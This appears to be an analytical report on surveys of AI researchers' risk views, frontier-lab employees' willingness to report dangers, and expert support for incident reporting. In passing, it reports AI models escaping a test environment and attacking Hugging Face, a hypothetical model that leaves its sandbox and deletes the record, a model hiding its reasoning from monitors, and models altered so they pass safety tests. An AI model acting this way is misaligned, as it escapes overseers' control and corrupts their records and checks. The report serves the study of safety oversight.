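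The gap between safety researchers and academics is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few respondents. The gap between academics and people in industry is smaller than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so safety staff at a frontier developer might answer differently.

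Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63 percent of respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. It could also be that worried people read more about safety. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and their opinions barely changed. A short text is a weak test, but this result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation.

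### What counts as a catastrophe

In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing, 36 percent agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war. Improve the News' *Survey* turned this into a headline that 36 percent of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe. But a researcher who put the chance at 1 percent could call it plausible without fearing it much. The 2022 survey predates the release of ChatGPT, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

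More recent figures can look far more alarming than 5 percent because the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. But "catastrophic" here could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. Even with practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including weapons, cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment. Some worries that O'Donovan and colleagues count as ordinary social harms are therefore catastrophic risks by this definition.

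Who is asked can change the result even more than the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard, asked an adapted version of AI Impacts' question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. According to the paper, self-selection probably explains much of the difference from AI Impacts' result, along with a small change of wording and more than two years of AI progress.

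That progress also means the main surveys are getting old. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but one person's warning doesn't show what the field thinks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests widespread unease, but someone could favour that policy because of jobs or misinformation as easily as because of extinction.

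### Disputes over framing, funding and who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts survey object first to its framing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

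Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, though not only about that. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before any about extinction. It argues that even unreliable guesses are informative, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is a good defence of the modest conclusion that many researchers don't dismiss the risk. It doesn't answer van Erven's objection, because a probability with no mechanism attached gives a developer's staff little idea of what to watch for.

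The second dispute is over whether AI Impacts' funding influenced the questions, as some researchers suspect. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, among others. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied widely. AI Impacts adds that such funding is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents about $50 each. The payments make it less likely that AI Impacts wanted a biased sample, but they are less relevant to its choice of subject, since a group that cares about existential risk will naturally ask about it.

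Critics also question who answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored the invitation and suspected that other busy, senior people did the same. AI Impacts replies that answers on existential risk stayed similar when the survey expanded from two venues to six. It adds that only 10.3 percent of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, but neither point shows what ethics researchers would have said.

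In a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano calculated how much self-selection could matter. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond as others, the share of all researchers who saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar would still be about 20 percent, down from about 40 percent. Christiano thought so large an effect implausible.

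AI Impacts has in turn criticised the UCL survey for a response rate of only 4 percent, for apparently not measuring nonresponse bias and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4 percent counts only the responses they analysed. They say they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, and they concede that some self-selection is likely. AI Impacts has the stronger method here, but the UCL result would hold even with considerable bias. If people whose top worry was existential risk had been only a third as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would still be below 10 percent.

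### Disagreement inside companies and what staff would report

These surveys provide little information about staff at frontier developers. In the UCL sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents at firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks and to name hype as their own main worry (7 percent versus 4 percent). But the firms could be any companies that use or study AI.

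In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing that development. A petition records only those who agree, so it can't show whether the signatories are typical of their colleagues.

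Staff who disagree about which dangers are serious will probably also disagree about which events to report, so two teams could see the same events and file very different numbers of reports. This is an inference, since none of these surveys asked about reporting. In Field's survey, 35 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and a colleague who thinks so might log the engineer's case, in which a model left its sandbox and deleted the record, as an ordinary bug. But 51 percent expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and a colleague who expects this might see the same event as an early warning. In the UCL survey, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use or misuse AI, and someone with that worry might watch customers closely and pay less attention to internal tests.

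The effect may be smaller than this suggests. Engineers who disagree about extinction risk can still agree that a model must not break into a company server. Only 17 percent of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and two thirds of the UCL sample agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Researchers could test the inference by asking staff which of several briefly described incidents they would report and comparing the answers with their views on risk.

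## What people who build AI say about speaking up at work

Surveys give a fair picture of how dangerous researchers think AI is, but much less evidence on whether the people who build it would speak up about a danger at work. The most striking figure, that 82 percent of AI workers have stayed silent, comes from a marketing agency whose question covered more than safety. Nobody appears to have published a reliable percentage for the staff of frontier developers. The evidence consists mainly of survey work by one non-profit, AIWI, and anonymized interviews.

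### What employees told AIWI

AIWI, formerly OAISIS, surveyed AI employees anonymously some time before June 2025. Wilson and colleagues summarise the result by saying that employees did not know of channels for reporting a concern, or feared retaliation if they used one. This one-sentence summary gives no percentages and doesn't show how many people had each problem. The two problems need different remedies, because a company can tell its staff about a channel in an email but is unlikely to persuade frightened people that way that the channel is safe.

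Wilson and colleagues also print three quotations, each credited only to an "AI employee", so they may not come from three different people. One is the remark about not knowing of any government channel. In another, the employee expects reporting through official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". In the third, the employee thinks telling journalists anonymously might work best for an urgent and serious concern, but would prefer a more structured channel if one existed.

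The subtle consequences the employee described would be hard to prove as retaliation. A dismissal has a date and usually a letter that a court can examine, but someone whose managers quietly stop giving her important work has little evidence. The employee was making a prediction, though, and may never have filed a report or seen a colleague file one.

AIWI has an interest in the subject. Its founder, Karl Koch, wrote the paper with four co-authors, and it asks Congress to pass a whistleblower law for AI. They call their findings "early evidence" and note that people who fear retaliation are hard to count. They said fuller results would follow in the coming months, but AIWI does not appear to have published them or said how many people answered.

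A later podcast episode with Koch, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, reported that most insiders at frontier developers did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half of the respondents doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. These findings presumably come from the same survey, and they are hard to weigh without the number of respondents. If 20 people answered, a result of one half would be consistent with a true share of about 28 to 72 percent. With 200 people, the range would be 43 to 57 percent. Neither range accounts for self-selection.

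Still, the finding about judgement deserves attention, because most discussion of whistleblowing is about fear. The engineer whose model left its sandbox and deleted the record might know where to report it and trust her employer, yet keep quiet because she isn't sure the incident matters. A second opinion might help her decide whether it does, which legal protection can't do.

AIWI offers a service that lets employees get an expert's view of a worry without revealing confidential information. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, insiders had repeatedly asked the group how they could do this. An employee sends a question through Tor, a network that hides who is connecting. AIWI and the employee then choose independent experts together, and AIWI contacts them and runs an anonymous question-and-answer exchange. Offering this service gives AIWI some reason to stress that employees doubt their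 own judgement, but it is just as likely that AIWI built the service because so many of them did.

### The survey with Coventry University

AIWI's later survey with Coventry University is more careful, and the university's ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take five minutes and the extended ones another ten. AIWI asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. Respondents can also book an interview, and AIWI stores contact details separately from the answers.

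Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI can check only indirectly that respondents work at these companies. It asks insider questions, removes contradictory answers, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and recruits through channels that give some indication of who is responding. But people whom a whistleblower group can reach through trusted contacts probably already know someone in its circle, and they may be more worried than their colleagues or more willing to talk. An open link would reach a wider range of staff, but outsiders could pose as employees, and checking the data afterwards could not guarantee that respondents were genuine.

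AIWI also tells respondents that it will not compare or rank companies. This is sensible because it gives loyal employees less reason to flatter their employer and angry ones less reason to punish it. But the published result may then reveal little about any one company. If the survey has the same number of respondents from each of the six companies and finds that 30 percent of all respondents fear retaliation, the share could be 30 percent at every company or 90 percent at one and 18 percent at the other five, and a regulator would want to know which.

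Koch told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* in late 2025 that one AI company, which Koch did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. The letter did not concern AIWI's survey with Coventry, but employees who hear of it may hesitate to answer anything AIWI sends them. AIWI is unlikely to match the harassment study at the Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, which had the company's cooperation and in which 63 percent of the workers approached took part.

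AIWI has promised a report on the results, but does not seem to have published it by early December 2026.

### Private interviews since 2024

The first large set of interviews came from Gladstone AI, a company commissioned by the US State Department to study the national security risks of advanced AI. Its report appeared in March 2024, when models were far weaker than today's, so it is useful mainly as history. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, only some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic.

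The report repeated some of the employees' worries without naming the employees or their companies. One person described what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" that came from not wanting to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another thought their company could not contain a system as capable as a human at most tasks, even though the company expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately judged that security at their companies would not stop a skilled attacker from stealing a model. A source with "direct knowledge" of one company thought the company was making superficial changes to its models to pass safety tests.

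The worry about containment looks less speculative now, because in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. This doesn't prove the anonymous employee right, since nobody outside Gladstone knows which company the employee meant.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive and one of the report's authors, told Perrigo that many of the people who confided in Gladstone thought they would probably lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. Most surveys leave out this reason for silence, which is different from fear of punishment. A senior researcher may be safe from dismissal and still decide that she can do more good at the next meeting than in a newspaper. She may be right, but the same reasoning could keep her silent for years. If a questionnaire lists only dismissal, lost equity and blacklisting, its results would leave her out or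 count her as someone with nothing to fear.

The most recent interviews are in Axios's *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

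The companies did not contradict much of this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These replies make it more believable that the debates took place, but they don't settle whether executives are out of touch, which employees and executives would naturally disagree about.

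### What an unnamed source can establish

An unnamed source can establish that something exists. If an employee with access to a model tells a reporter that the model hid its reasoning from monitors, and the reporter checks who she is, readers have some reason to think it happened. The evidence is stronger if several people independently describe the same event, and stronger still if documents or later events confirm their accounts.

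Unnamed sources can't establish how common a view is, and "many employees" doesn't specify a proportion. If two companies had 5,000 employees between them and only 1 percent were alarmed, that would still be 50 people, about twice as many as Axios needed for its article. Mills's sources also included people outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many had seen the models themselves and how many had heard about them from a colleague. If two dozen people all heard the same story from one team, their accounts would amount to one source.

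Alarmed people are also more likely to end up in such interviews, because they and reporters both have reasons to talk to each other. Harris described Gladstone as "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and people without such doubts had little reason to contact it. Interviewers could partly correct for this by asking each source to describe colleagues who disagree with them. Mills did report that employees were divided, which makes the article more useful than a collection of warnings.

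Anonymity has become common among people who speak out. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. The 30 anonymous cases outnumber all the named cases AIWI has documented over nearly a decade. AIWI selected these cases, so they are not a full count, and journalists' growing interest in AI could explain part of the rise. But they show that some employees who won't give their names will still share their concerns, so counting only named whistleblowers underestimates how many people speak out.

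### Employees who speak openly

Fear has not kept some frontier staff from voicing concerns publicly. By September 2026, more than 1,300 frontier employees had signed the July letter on the pace of AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Mills recounts that in the same month, the head of alignment at Anthropic wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes researchers who openly challenge their own executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI itself says its policy follows from what it sees in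 its technology. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism.

Curi attributes this to bargaining power. The best researchers are so scarce that their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and some receive their shares on favourable schedules. An employer who punished one of them would risk losing that person to a rival. Few employees have that much bargaining power. A contractor who labels data, or an engineer two years out of university, cannot assume that executives who tolerate a famous colleague's criticism would also tolerate hers.

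The risk of speaking up also depends on the subject. A letter about the pace of AI reveals no company secrets, and more than a thousand people shared the risk of signing it. The engineer with the deleted log would be alone, and she could hardly describe what she saw without describing an internal test. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they would remind staff that sharing a document is riskier than sharing an opinion about AI.

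Employees can dissent openly about AI risk in general while staying silent about specific incidents at their own company. A researcher may post freely about extinction and say nothing about a failed test on her own team. If a survey's only question were whether employees feel free to "express concerns about AI safety," the results would mix the two and would probably overstate how open the company is about particular incidents.

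### Where the 82 percent comes from

The Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, published a survey of AI workers in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the headline finding that 82 percent had stayed silent on safety concerns. The body of the article specifies that these workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. The survey also found that 54 percent had done so more than once.

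The 82 percent covers people who stayed silent about concerns over safety, capability or accuracy, but the headline mentions only safety. The figure would include both an engineer who ignored a sales slide that overstated a product's accuracy and one who kept quiet about a suspicion that a model could help someone make a weapon. The first case is probably more common. Nearly a quarter of respondents said their company overstated what its AI could do, so the questionnaire clearly covered exaggeration, and respondents may have had it in mind. If half of the people who stayed silent were thinking only of capability or accuracy, the figure for safety would be 41 percent, but the actual fraction can't be determined from the 82 percent alone.

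The question is also about meetings, where people stay quiet for many reasons and often raise the matter afterwards. The engineer with the deleted log might say nothing in the meeting and tell her manager within the hour, but she would still count as silent. The reported wording sets no time limit, so staying quiet in a single meeting years ago is enough. The 82 percent figure is not very surprising, because most people in most professions have probably kept a doubt to themselves in a meeting at least once.

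When Movchan asked why people had stayed silent, 42 percent named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing equity, meaning company shares they own or expect to receive. If these are percentages of the people who had stayed silent, as the article suggests, they come to about 34 and 33 percent of all respondents. The question described the silence as professionally risky before asking for reasons, which steered people towards answers about their careers. The 82 percent also leaves out people who kept quiet because they expected nobody to act, unless they also felt at risk.

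Judging by these answers, at least a third of the respondents probably worked at companies that pay partly in shares, because only people who have equity, or might get it, can fear losing it. Frontier developers pay this way, but so do thousands of start-ups.

Knowing how many people answered and how Movchan found them would help most in judging how far to trust the survey. If only half the field had actually stayed silent, those people would need to have been roughly 4.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else to produce the survey's result (82 ÷ 18). That would be a large distortion for a survey of a random sample, but an invitation that mentioned silence or dishonesty could produce it. The respondents were certainly worried about AI, since 72 percent said they would support a pause on AI capabilities. But opinion has moved quickly in 2026, so this may reflect the field rather than a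 skewed sample.

Marketing agencies like Movchan's publish surveys partly to get into the news, and a large, alarming number helps. Mousicos also reports that many respondents would leave for a company with a more honest public position, which suits a firm that sells advice on public image. These incentives don't make the figures false. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people in AI companies have held back in meetings, partly for reasons of money and reputation, but it is poor evidence of how many have concealed a danger.

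### Engineers outside the frontier developers

Older and broader studies of engineers report less dramatic numbers but explain more. In *It's about power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software on five continents. Many did not work on AI, and the study predates most of today's AI industry. Participants named their own concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance, advertising and privacy.

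Widder and colleagues then asked what people had done about these concerns. Many had recognised a problem but could not get it resolved. Some could not risk their jobs, and others worked in organisations whose incentives discouraged fixing the problem. The researchers concluded that helping engineers to spot ethical problems achieves little if the engineers lack the power to act on them. Movchan's question divides people into those who spoke up and those who did not, so it does not separate out engineers who were heard politely but changed nothing.

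*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) covers people who build products on models that others have trained. The researchers interviewed 18 of them, surveyed 86 and analysed 874 cases from the AI Incident Database. Most developers were well aware of safety problems, such as leaked data and biased output, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they chose a model. They lacked concrete guidelines, and the models came with poor documentation.

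The study was more about safety practices than speaking up, so it doesn't show whether these developers fear retaliation. It is relevant because people without guidelines have no clear standard to cite when reporting a problem. If nobody has written down how much biased output is too much, a manager can easily dismiss an engineer's complaint as an opinion. The same difficulty may explain why AIWI's respondents doubted their own judgement, although frontier staff have far more information about the models than the people who build on them.

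Neither sample is large or represents a known population. Even if the 86 respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error for a result near 50 percent would be about 11 percentage points. The interviews are more valuable because they show how concerns end up unresolved.

### People who use AI at work

Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, ran the largest survey on the subject, covering 2,400 executives and employees who mostly use AI and do not build it. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reported that three in ten employees felt unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical behaviour by an AI system because they feared retaliation, while 90 percent of executives thought staff were comfortable raising such concerns.

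The makeup of the sample is uncertain. HRreview says all 2,400 people were in the United Kingdom. Fortune (2026), writing in April about what appears to be the same survey, says they were in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. It adds that 1,200 were senior executives and that a research firm, Workplace Intelligence, worked on the survey with Writer. If Fortune is right, the finding about fear is based on about 1,200 employees, half the sample.

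The 30 and 90 percent figures can both be accurate. If three in ten employees say they feel unsafe, an executive who believes that staff are generally comfortable is right about the majority. To show that executives are mistaken, Writer would have to ask them what share of their employees feel unsafe and compare their answers with what employees in the same companies say. The comparison does suggest that many executives overlook a sizeable minority, which is a problem because a company can miss a serious fault if even one employee is too frightened to report it.

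The survey also found that 28 percent of employees had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. The two percentages don't show how many of these employees also felt unsafe reporting harmful outputs, which is what a company would most want to know. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 28 percent of all employees.

Writer's use of the word "sabotage" calls for some caution. Fortune reports that 29 percent of employees, and 44 percent of those in Generation Z, admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. The sabotage included using unapproved AI tools and putting company information into public ones. But HRreview reports that 40 percent of the people who used banned tools said they were doing "whatever it takes" to complete their work, which is nearly the opposite of sabotage. Writer sells approved tools to large companies, so it benefits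 if executives worry about unapproved ones. It has less to gain from the finding about retaliation, which makes that finding somewhat more credible.

The Writer report suggests one way fear could arise even in a well-meaning company. Employees under pressure to adopt AI may worry that complaining will make them look resistant to innovation. Something similar could happen at a frontier developer, where the pressure is to build and release models, and the employee who told Gladstone about a reluctance to slow down described much the same thing. The comparison is otherwise weak. An office worker who reports a biased chatbot is usually criticising another company's product, and she owns no shares in that company and knows none of its secrets. An engineer at a frontier developer would be criticising the work that pays her and her colleagues.

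### Where the samples agree

Fear for one's career is the most widely supported finding. It appears in AIWI's survey, Gladstone's interviews, Widder and colleagues' study of engineers, and the figures from Movchan and Writer. These groups had different interests and reached different people, so a shared bias is unlikely to explain all of it. People mention lost influence, lost equity, quiet disadvantage and a bad name in the industry, and dismissal is not the most prominent fear. A company can protect equity by contract, but it can do much less about blacklisting, because the employers who might turn an applicant away are its competitors.

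The evidence that AI staff do not know their reporting channels is narrower than it seems, because Wilson and colleagues and The Cognitive Revolution both rely on AIWI's contact with insiders. The finding is still plausible. OpenAI did not publish its whistleblowing policy until October 2024, and Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to become only the second major AI company to publish one. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to ask about the company's procedures. That suggests why ignorance can last, since asking how to report something hints to colleagues that there is something to report. Staff may have become better informed since AIWI asked, because of published policies, new laws and the incidents of 2026.

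The belief that reporting achieves nothing is the hardest reason for silence to assess, because neither Movchan's published figures nor Writer's show how many people kept quiet for this reason. Some insiders told AIWI that they expected reports to be ineffective, Mills's sources expected executives to put profits first, and many of the engineers in *It's about power* could not get their concerns resolved. This belief may deserve more attention than it gets. Even if a company removed every risk of retaliation, employees who expected their reports to be ignored would have little reason to write them. But the employees who pushed OpenAI towards supporting regulation evidently thought that speaking up could work, and they seem to have been right.

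The reasons for staying silent also affect each other. An employee may accept a risk to her career if she is confident that her report will prevent a disaster, but not if she expects nobody to read it. If she doubts that the danger is real, even a small risk may stop her. Surveys in which people tick separate reasons cannot show this, and two employees who tick "fear of retaliation" may need different things before they would speak up.

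### What nobody has measured

No published survey appears to show what share of staff at any frontier developer have seen something they considered dangerous, or what share of those people told someone. Both figures are needed to interpret the share of staff who have kept quiet. If that share is 5 percent, the company may have few dangers to report, its staff may report nearly all the dangers they see, or they may have stopped looking for them.

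No one has measured how serious the concerns that people keep to themselves are. Movchan counted the times people stayed silent, which could include anything from a doubtful statistic to a model that escaped a test. A few unreported escapes would matter more than hundreds of unreported doubtful statistics. Researchers could ask for a short description of each concern, but a description detailed enough to judge its seriousness could identify the person who wrote it.

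There is also almost no public information about what happens after an employee speaks up. The companies know how many reports their internal channels receive, how many lead to a change, and what later happens to the people who made them. Koch has asked them to publish such statistics, but OpenAI had not committed to doing so at the time of Transformer's article. Without these statistics, nobody can compare the retaliation employees expect with the retaliation that occurs. If the fear is exaggerated, honest figures would encourage people to report, but if it is accurate, a campaign urging employees to trust internal channels would expose those who followed the advice to retaliation.

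None of the surveys seems to have been repeated with the same questions and comparable groups of frontier staff. AIWI's first survey came before California's whistleblower protections and the attack on Hugging Face. Employees may have become bolder since then, as the open letters suggest, or more careful, as the growing number of anonymous disclosures might suggest. It is even harder to judge this for contractors, who often test models or label data and have less job security than employees. AIWI's new survey may not reach them, because it invites "any employee" of the six companies.

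## What experts say developers should disclose

AI governance experts have less to fear from answering a survey than employees do, and they have given researchers clearer answers. In the two main surveys, large majorities said developers should report safety incidents, or said such reports would reduce risk. But the researchers asked about reporting in general terms, so the answers give little guidance on who should receive a report, how soon, or whether the public should see it. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, and only one includes many people who work at frontier developers.

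### Near-unanimity in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 answered in April and May 2023. Of these, 25 worked at "AGI labs", a term that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profits. Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

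One statement was that labs should report accidents and near misses both to each other and to "appropriate state actors". Of the 51 respondents, 49 (96.1 percent) agreed, including 39 (76.5 percent of all respondents) who strongly agreed. One strongly disagreed and one did not know. The mean score was 1.71 among lab staff, 1.73 among academics and 1.64 in civil society. One person in a group of 11 choosing "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree" would account for the gap between the last two. The lab staff's support is more notable than that gap, because their own employers would have to do the reporting.

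Even if all 41 people who did not respond had disagreed, a majority would still have agreed (49 of the 92, or 53 percent). Few surveys of AI professionals have a high enough response rate for a majority to remain under that assumption.

However, the 53 percent applies only to the 92 people on the list, and Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably favoured experts they already knew. The paper names the 33 respondents who gave permission. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at the other three labs. OpenAI staff may be among the unnamed respondents.

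Respondents also agreed with almost everything else. On average, 85.2 percent of them agreed with each statement, and only 4.5 percent of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording contributed to this, since people who disagree about the details of a practice can all endorse the general idea. Incident reporting still had the tenth-highest mean rating of the 50 statements.

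### What the 96 percent leaves open

The statement covers both accidents and near misses, and reporting to both the government and other labs. Experts could easily have agreed with it whether they wanted labs to report every near miss to the government or to report only accidents there and discuss near misses among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum now treats formal notices to an authority and informal exchange between companies as separate activities, and agreement in 2023 could have meant support for either.

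The statement also set no deadline and left unclear whether reports should be public. It gave "an AI incident database" as an example of how to report, and the paper's discussion names the AI Incident Database, which anyone can read. Some respondents may therefore have assumed that reports would be published, and others that they would be confidential.

Their answers to other statements suggest that the recipient matters. Some of these statements were optional, so fewer people rated them.

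| What labs should do | Answers | Agreed | Mean (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 51 | 96.1% | 1.72 |
| Share information about security threats and incidents with each other | 38 | 92.1% | 1.49 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 37 | 86.5% | 1.43 |
| Publish results of outside scrutiny | 38 | 89.5% | 1.42 |
| Notify a state actor before deploying a powerful model | 51 | 72.5% | 0.90 |
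| Notify people the model will harm before deploying it | 36 | 55.6% | 0.89 |
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 38 | 42.1% | 0.44 |

Telling other labs about a coming release was the least popular of the 50 ideas. Few respondents opposed it, but 29 percent of those who rated it were neutral and 16 percent did not know. An expert could reasonably want labs to warn each other about accidents but keep their launch dates from competitors. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, and some respondents may have thought the idea unrealistic.

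Lab staff averaged 0.55 and academics 1.45 on whether labs should tell a government before a release. The researchers found no statistically significant difference. The gap is about 2.8 times its standard error, which would usually count as significant in a single comparison, but they compared several groups on 50 statements, and chance could well produce one gap this large among so many comparisons. The gap was similar on registering large training runs with a government (0.87 for lab staff and 1.64 for academics). Lab staff may accept reporting after something goes wrong more readily than giving officials advance notice of their plans, but a larger survey would have to confirm this.

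The paper also reports that, overall, lab staff (mean 1.54) agreed with the statements more than academics did (mean 1.16). That result is doubtful, because the paper's means for the individual statements average about 1.4 for both groups.

Respondents supported a statement that labs should publish risk assessments, but it made a large exception for anything that would "unduly reveal proprietary information" or create a significant risk. The lab itself would presumably decide what fell under the exception. The survey had no equivalent statement on publishing incidents.

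During the survey period, Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop with 21 of the experts they had invited. Participants named several obstacles to good practice, including that plaintiffs could use a lab's disclosures as evidence in a lawsuit, that competition law might restrict cooperation between labs, and that no lab would want to give up profits for safety unless its rivals did too. These obstacles help explain how a lab can hesitate to report even when its staff almost unanimously support reporting.

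### Which measures experts expected to work in 2024

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked whether 27 measures, if adopted by the providers of large AI models, would "effectively reduce" four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and harmful bias. Three of the six researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI.

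The researchers invited 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. They excluded the answers of another 29 who started but did not finish. Only six respondents (7.9 percent) worked in industry, compared with 17.2 percent of those invited. About one in nine of the invited industry experts completed the survey, compared with one in four overall, so it mainly shows what academics and non-profit staff think.

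Incident reporting was the most widely supported measure. Between 70 and 91 percent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that "safety incident reports and security information sharing" would be effective, compared with 62 to 87 percent for independent audits before release and 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before release. These differences are small. Among 76 people, the gap between 91 and 87 percent is about three people. The survey shows that incident reporting is among the leading measures, but can't establish that it is the best.

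The ranking also changed with the question. When the experts had to choose the ten measures that would work best together, almost two thirds included independent audits, more than chose any other measure. A trial survey of 15 people at a conference in June 2024 listed incident reports and security information sharing separately, and neither was among the five highest-rated measures. That sample is tiny and the question was somewhat different, but a combined item can attract support from people who care about only one of its parts. The main survey's item combined even more than the 2023 statement had. It covered actual harms, near misses, intelligence about cyber threats and reports of security breaches, all of which the developer would share with "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments".

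Uuk and colleagues also collected written comments, which give more detail on what a good reporting system would need. Several experts compared incident reporting with the system in aviation. They stressed prompt reports, clear procedures, incentives to report and the inclusion of near misses. Some wanted reports to go to both governments and other AI companies, and one warned that recipients could get more information than they could handle.

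The experts valued reporting most for security risks, such as attacks on infrastructure, and some expected it to help less with bias or harm to democracy. One thought it worked better for separate events than for harm that accumulates. This distinction is sensible because an engineer whose model left its sandbox can report the date and the server, while a chatbot's gradual harm to a country's political debate has no specific date to report.

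### Whistleblower protection

None of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey mentioned whistleblowers. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing, one respondent suggested that labs should adequately protect whistleblowers. We don't know how the other respondents would have voted on this, but most would probably have agreed, given how they rated the 50 statements.

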